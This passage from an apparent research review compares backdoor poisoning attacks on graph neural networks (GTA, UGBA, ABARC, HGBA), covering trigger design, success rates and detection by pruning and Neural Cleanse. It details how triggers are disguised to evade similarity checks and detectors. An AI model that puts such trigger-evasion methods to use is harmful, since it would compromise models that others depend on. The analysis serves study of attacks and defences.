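Dividing a network into neighbourhoods only partly removes the defender's disadvantage, because there are many neighbourhoods and few are poisoned. Suppose a detector flags 90% of poisoned inputs and 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 molecules with 50 poisoned, it would flag 45 poisoned and about 48 clean ones, so roughly half of its alarms would be correct. Among the roughly 135,000 papers in the OGB-arxiv training graph, it would flag 144 poisoned and nearly 6,800 clean ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The defender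 could raise this to about 15% by checking only labelled papers, since Dai and colleagues' attack gives every poisoned paper a label.

This disadvantage comes from how few examples the attacker needs to poison, so a graph-level attack that needed fewer poisoned examples would benefit in the same way. The disadvantage does not affect the AUC, which does not depend on how rare the poisoned inputs are.

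Defenders of networks do examine neighbourhoods. Edge pruning almost completely stopped GTA on OGB-arxiv, even though GTA's triggers were a small part of the network. When Dai and colleagues plotted the similarity of linked nodes, GTA's trigger edges had noticeably low values, while those of their own attack, UGBA, looked like clean edges. Without its similarity constraint, UGBA did much worse against pruning combined with discarding labels. The size of the network did not hide the triggers from a local check, so the attacker had to disguise them locally as well.

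A detector for whole graphs therefore works well against attacks on graph classification but has no direct counterpart for a single network. This does not show that a node-level trigger looks more normal than a graph-level trigger to someone who examines the right neighbourhood.

### ABARC: similar success at both levels

Wang and colleagues ran no experiments on node classification, so their results can't test their comparison. Two other attacks provide some evidence because their designers tested them on both nodes and graphs.

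Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, describe ABARC, which uses altered features as its trigger. To attack a graph, the attacker changes the features of a random 20% of its nodes and leaves the edges unchanged. To attack a node, the attacker changes the 30% of its features that matter most to the prediction, then removes its edges to dissimilar neighbours so that those neighbours interfere less with the trigger. At both levels, the new values must stay within the normal range, have the right type (for example, an atomic number must be an integer) and keep the features similar enough to the originals.

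Without a defence, ABARC's success rate was 96.4% to 100% on three graph-level datasets and 95.9% to 100% on three node-level datasets, averaging 98.6% at both levels. GTA's success rates in the same study were also similar across levels, at 97.6% to 100% for graphs and 94.3% to 100% for nodes. These results provide no evidence that graphs are harder to manipulate than nodes.

The settings were not matched, though. The attacker had access to 1% of the data in the graph-level attack and 5% in the node-level attack, and the datasets and triggers differed. Only the node-level attack removed edges. The graph test sets were also small, so one PROTEINS_full graph changed the success rate by nearly two percentage points.

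On stealth, ABARC slightly supports Wang and colleagues. When Dong and colleagues required the altered features to be more similar to the originals, the success rate fell noticeably on graphs but hardly changed on nodes. They suggest this is because nodes in their networks have many features (1,433 for each paper in Cora), so changing some of them has little effect on the similarity. The node-level attack also benefits from removing edges, which the similarity score does not measure. The difference may therefore come from the data and the measure of stealth rather than the type of task.

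They also used Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained model for a backdoor. It found clear signs of the random-subgraph attack in a graph classifier but failed to detect any of the attacks on nodes. This again lends some support to Wang and colleagues' view, but the study did not include the random-subgraph attack on nodes, so the difference could be due to the choice of attacks.

Dong and colleagues say that backdoors become harder to hide as graphs grow, whereas the minimum TV in Wang and colleagues' theorem shrinks. Both can be true because ABARC's trigger grows with the graph, keeping its share at 20%, while the natural variation of the average falls. For the simple detector above, the AUC would rise from about 95% for a 16-node graph to more than 99% for a 39-node graph.

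ABARC's constraints also leave some obvious errors in molecules. In a worked example, Dong and colleagues give two trigger atoms identical features, including their coordinates, which puts both atoms in the same place. They acknowledge that the attack does not check whether the atoms' valence electrons are compatible, and that it cannot reach a high success rate if they must be. This is an obstacle for attacks on molecules, but it comes from chemistry and would not apply to every kind of graph.

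### HGBA: a gap with other explanations

*Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces HGBA, an attack designed for networks with several types of nodes and edges and then adapted to ordinary graphs. Its trigger consists of new connections between existing nodes. In a network, the attacker links every poisoned node to the node with the lowest betweenness centrality, the one that lies on the fewest shortest paths between other nodes. In graph classification, the attacker connects the three nodes with the lowest betweenness centrality in each poisoned graph.

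HGBA succeeded 62.5% to 73.6% of the time on PROTEINS, depending on the classifier. On three citation networks, its average success rates were 85.6%, 95.5% and 95.8%. This gap fits the claim that whole graphs are harder to attack, but the triggers are also very different. In the citation networks, every poisoned node has the same new neighbour with the same features, which a model can easily recognise. The trigger in PROTEINS is three connected nodes, which may be too common in proteins to be strong evidence for the target label.

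The results on PROTEINS also depend heavily on the set-up. In the same experiment, GTA succeeded 41.4% to 65.5% of the time, compared with 73.2% to 94.0% in Wang and colleagues' tests on PROTEINS_full. Some of HGBA's gap could come from similar differences in set-up.

Chen and colleagues point out a further problem with node-level success rates. Earlier studies attached triggers to many test nodes at the same time, and because nodes influence one another, one node's trigger can change the prediction for another. The measured success rate can then be too high or too low. This interference does not occur between separate graphs. Dong and colleagues added triggers to half of their test nodes, so it may have affected their node-level results.

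### What a matched comparison would measure

Neither ABARC nor HGBA provides a matched comparison of node-level and graph-level attacks, and neither reports a detection AUC at either level. Their results provide some evidence about whether graphs are harder to manipulate, but very little about whether the manipulation is harder to hide.

A matched experiment could treat each node's K-hop neighbourhood as a separate graph. One model would predict the central node's label from that node's vector alone, and the other would predict it from the pooled vectors of the whole neighbourhood. The attacker could then use the same triggers against both models, and the defender could use the same detector.

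If the defender examines the same unit in both cases and the triggers are identical, the detector would receive identical graphs and its AUC would be the same for both models. Graph-level attacks would be harder to hide only if the graph-level model were harder to manipulate, so that the attack needed a larger or more unusual trigger to reach the same success rate.
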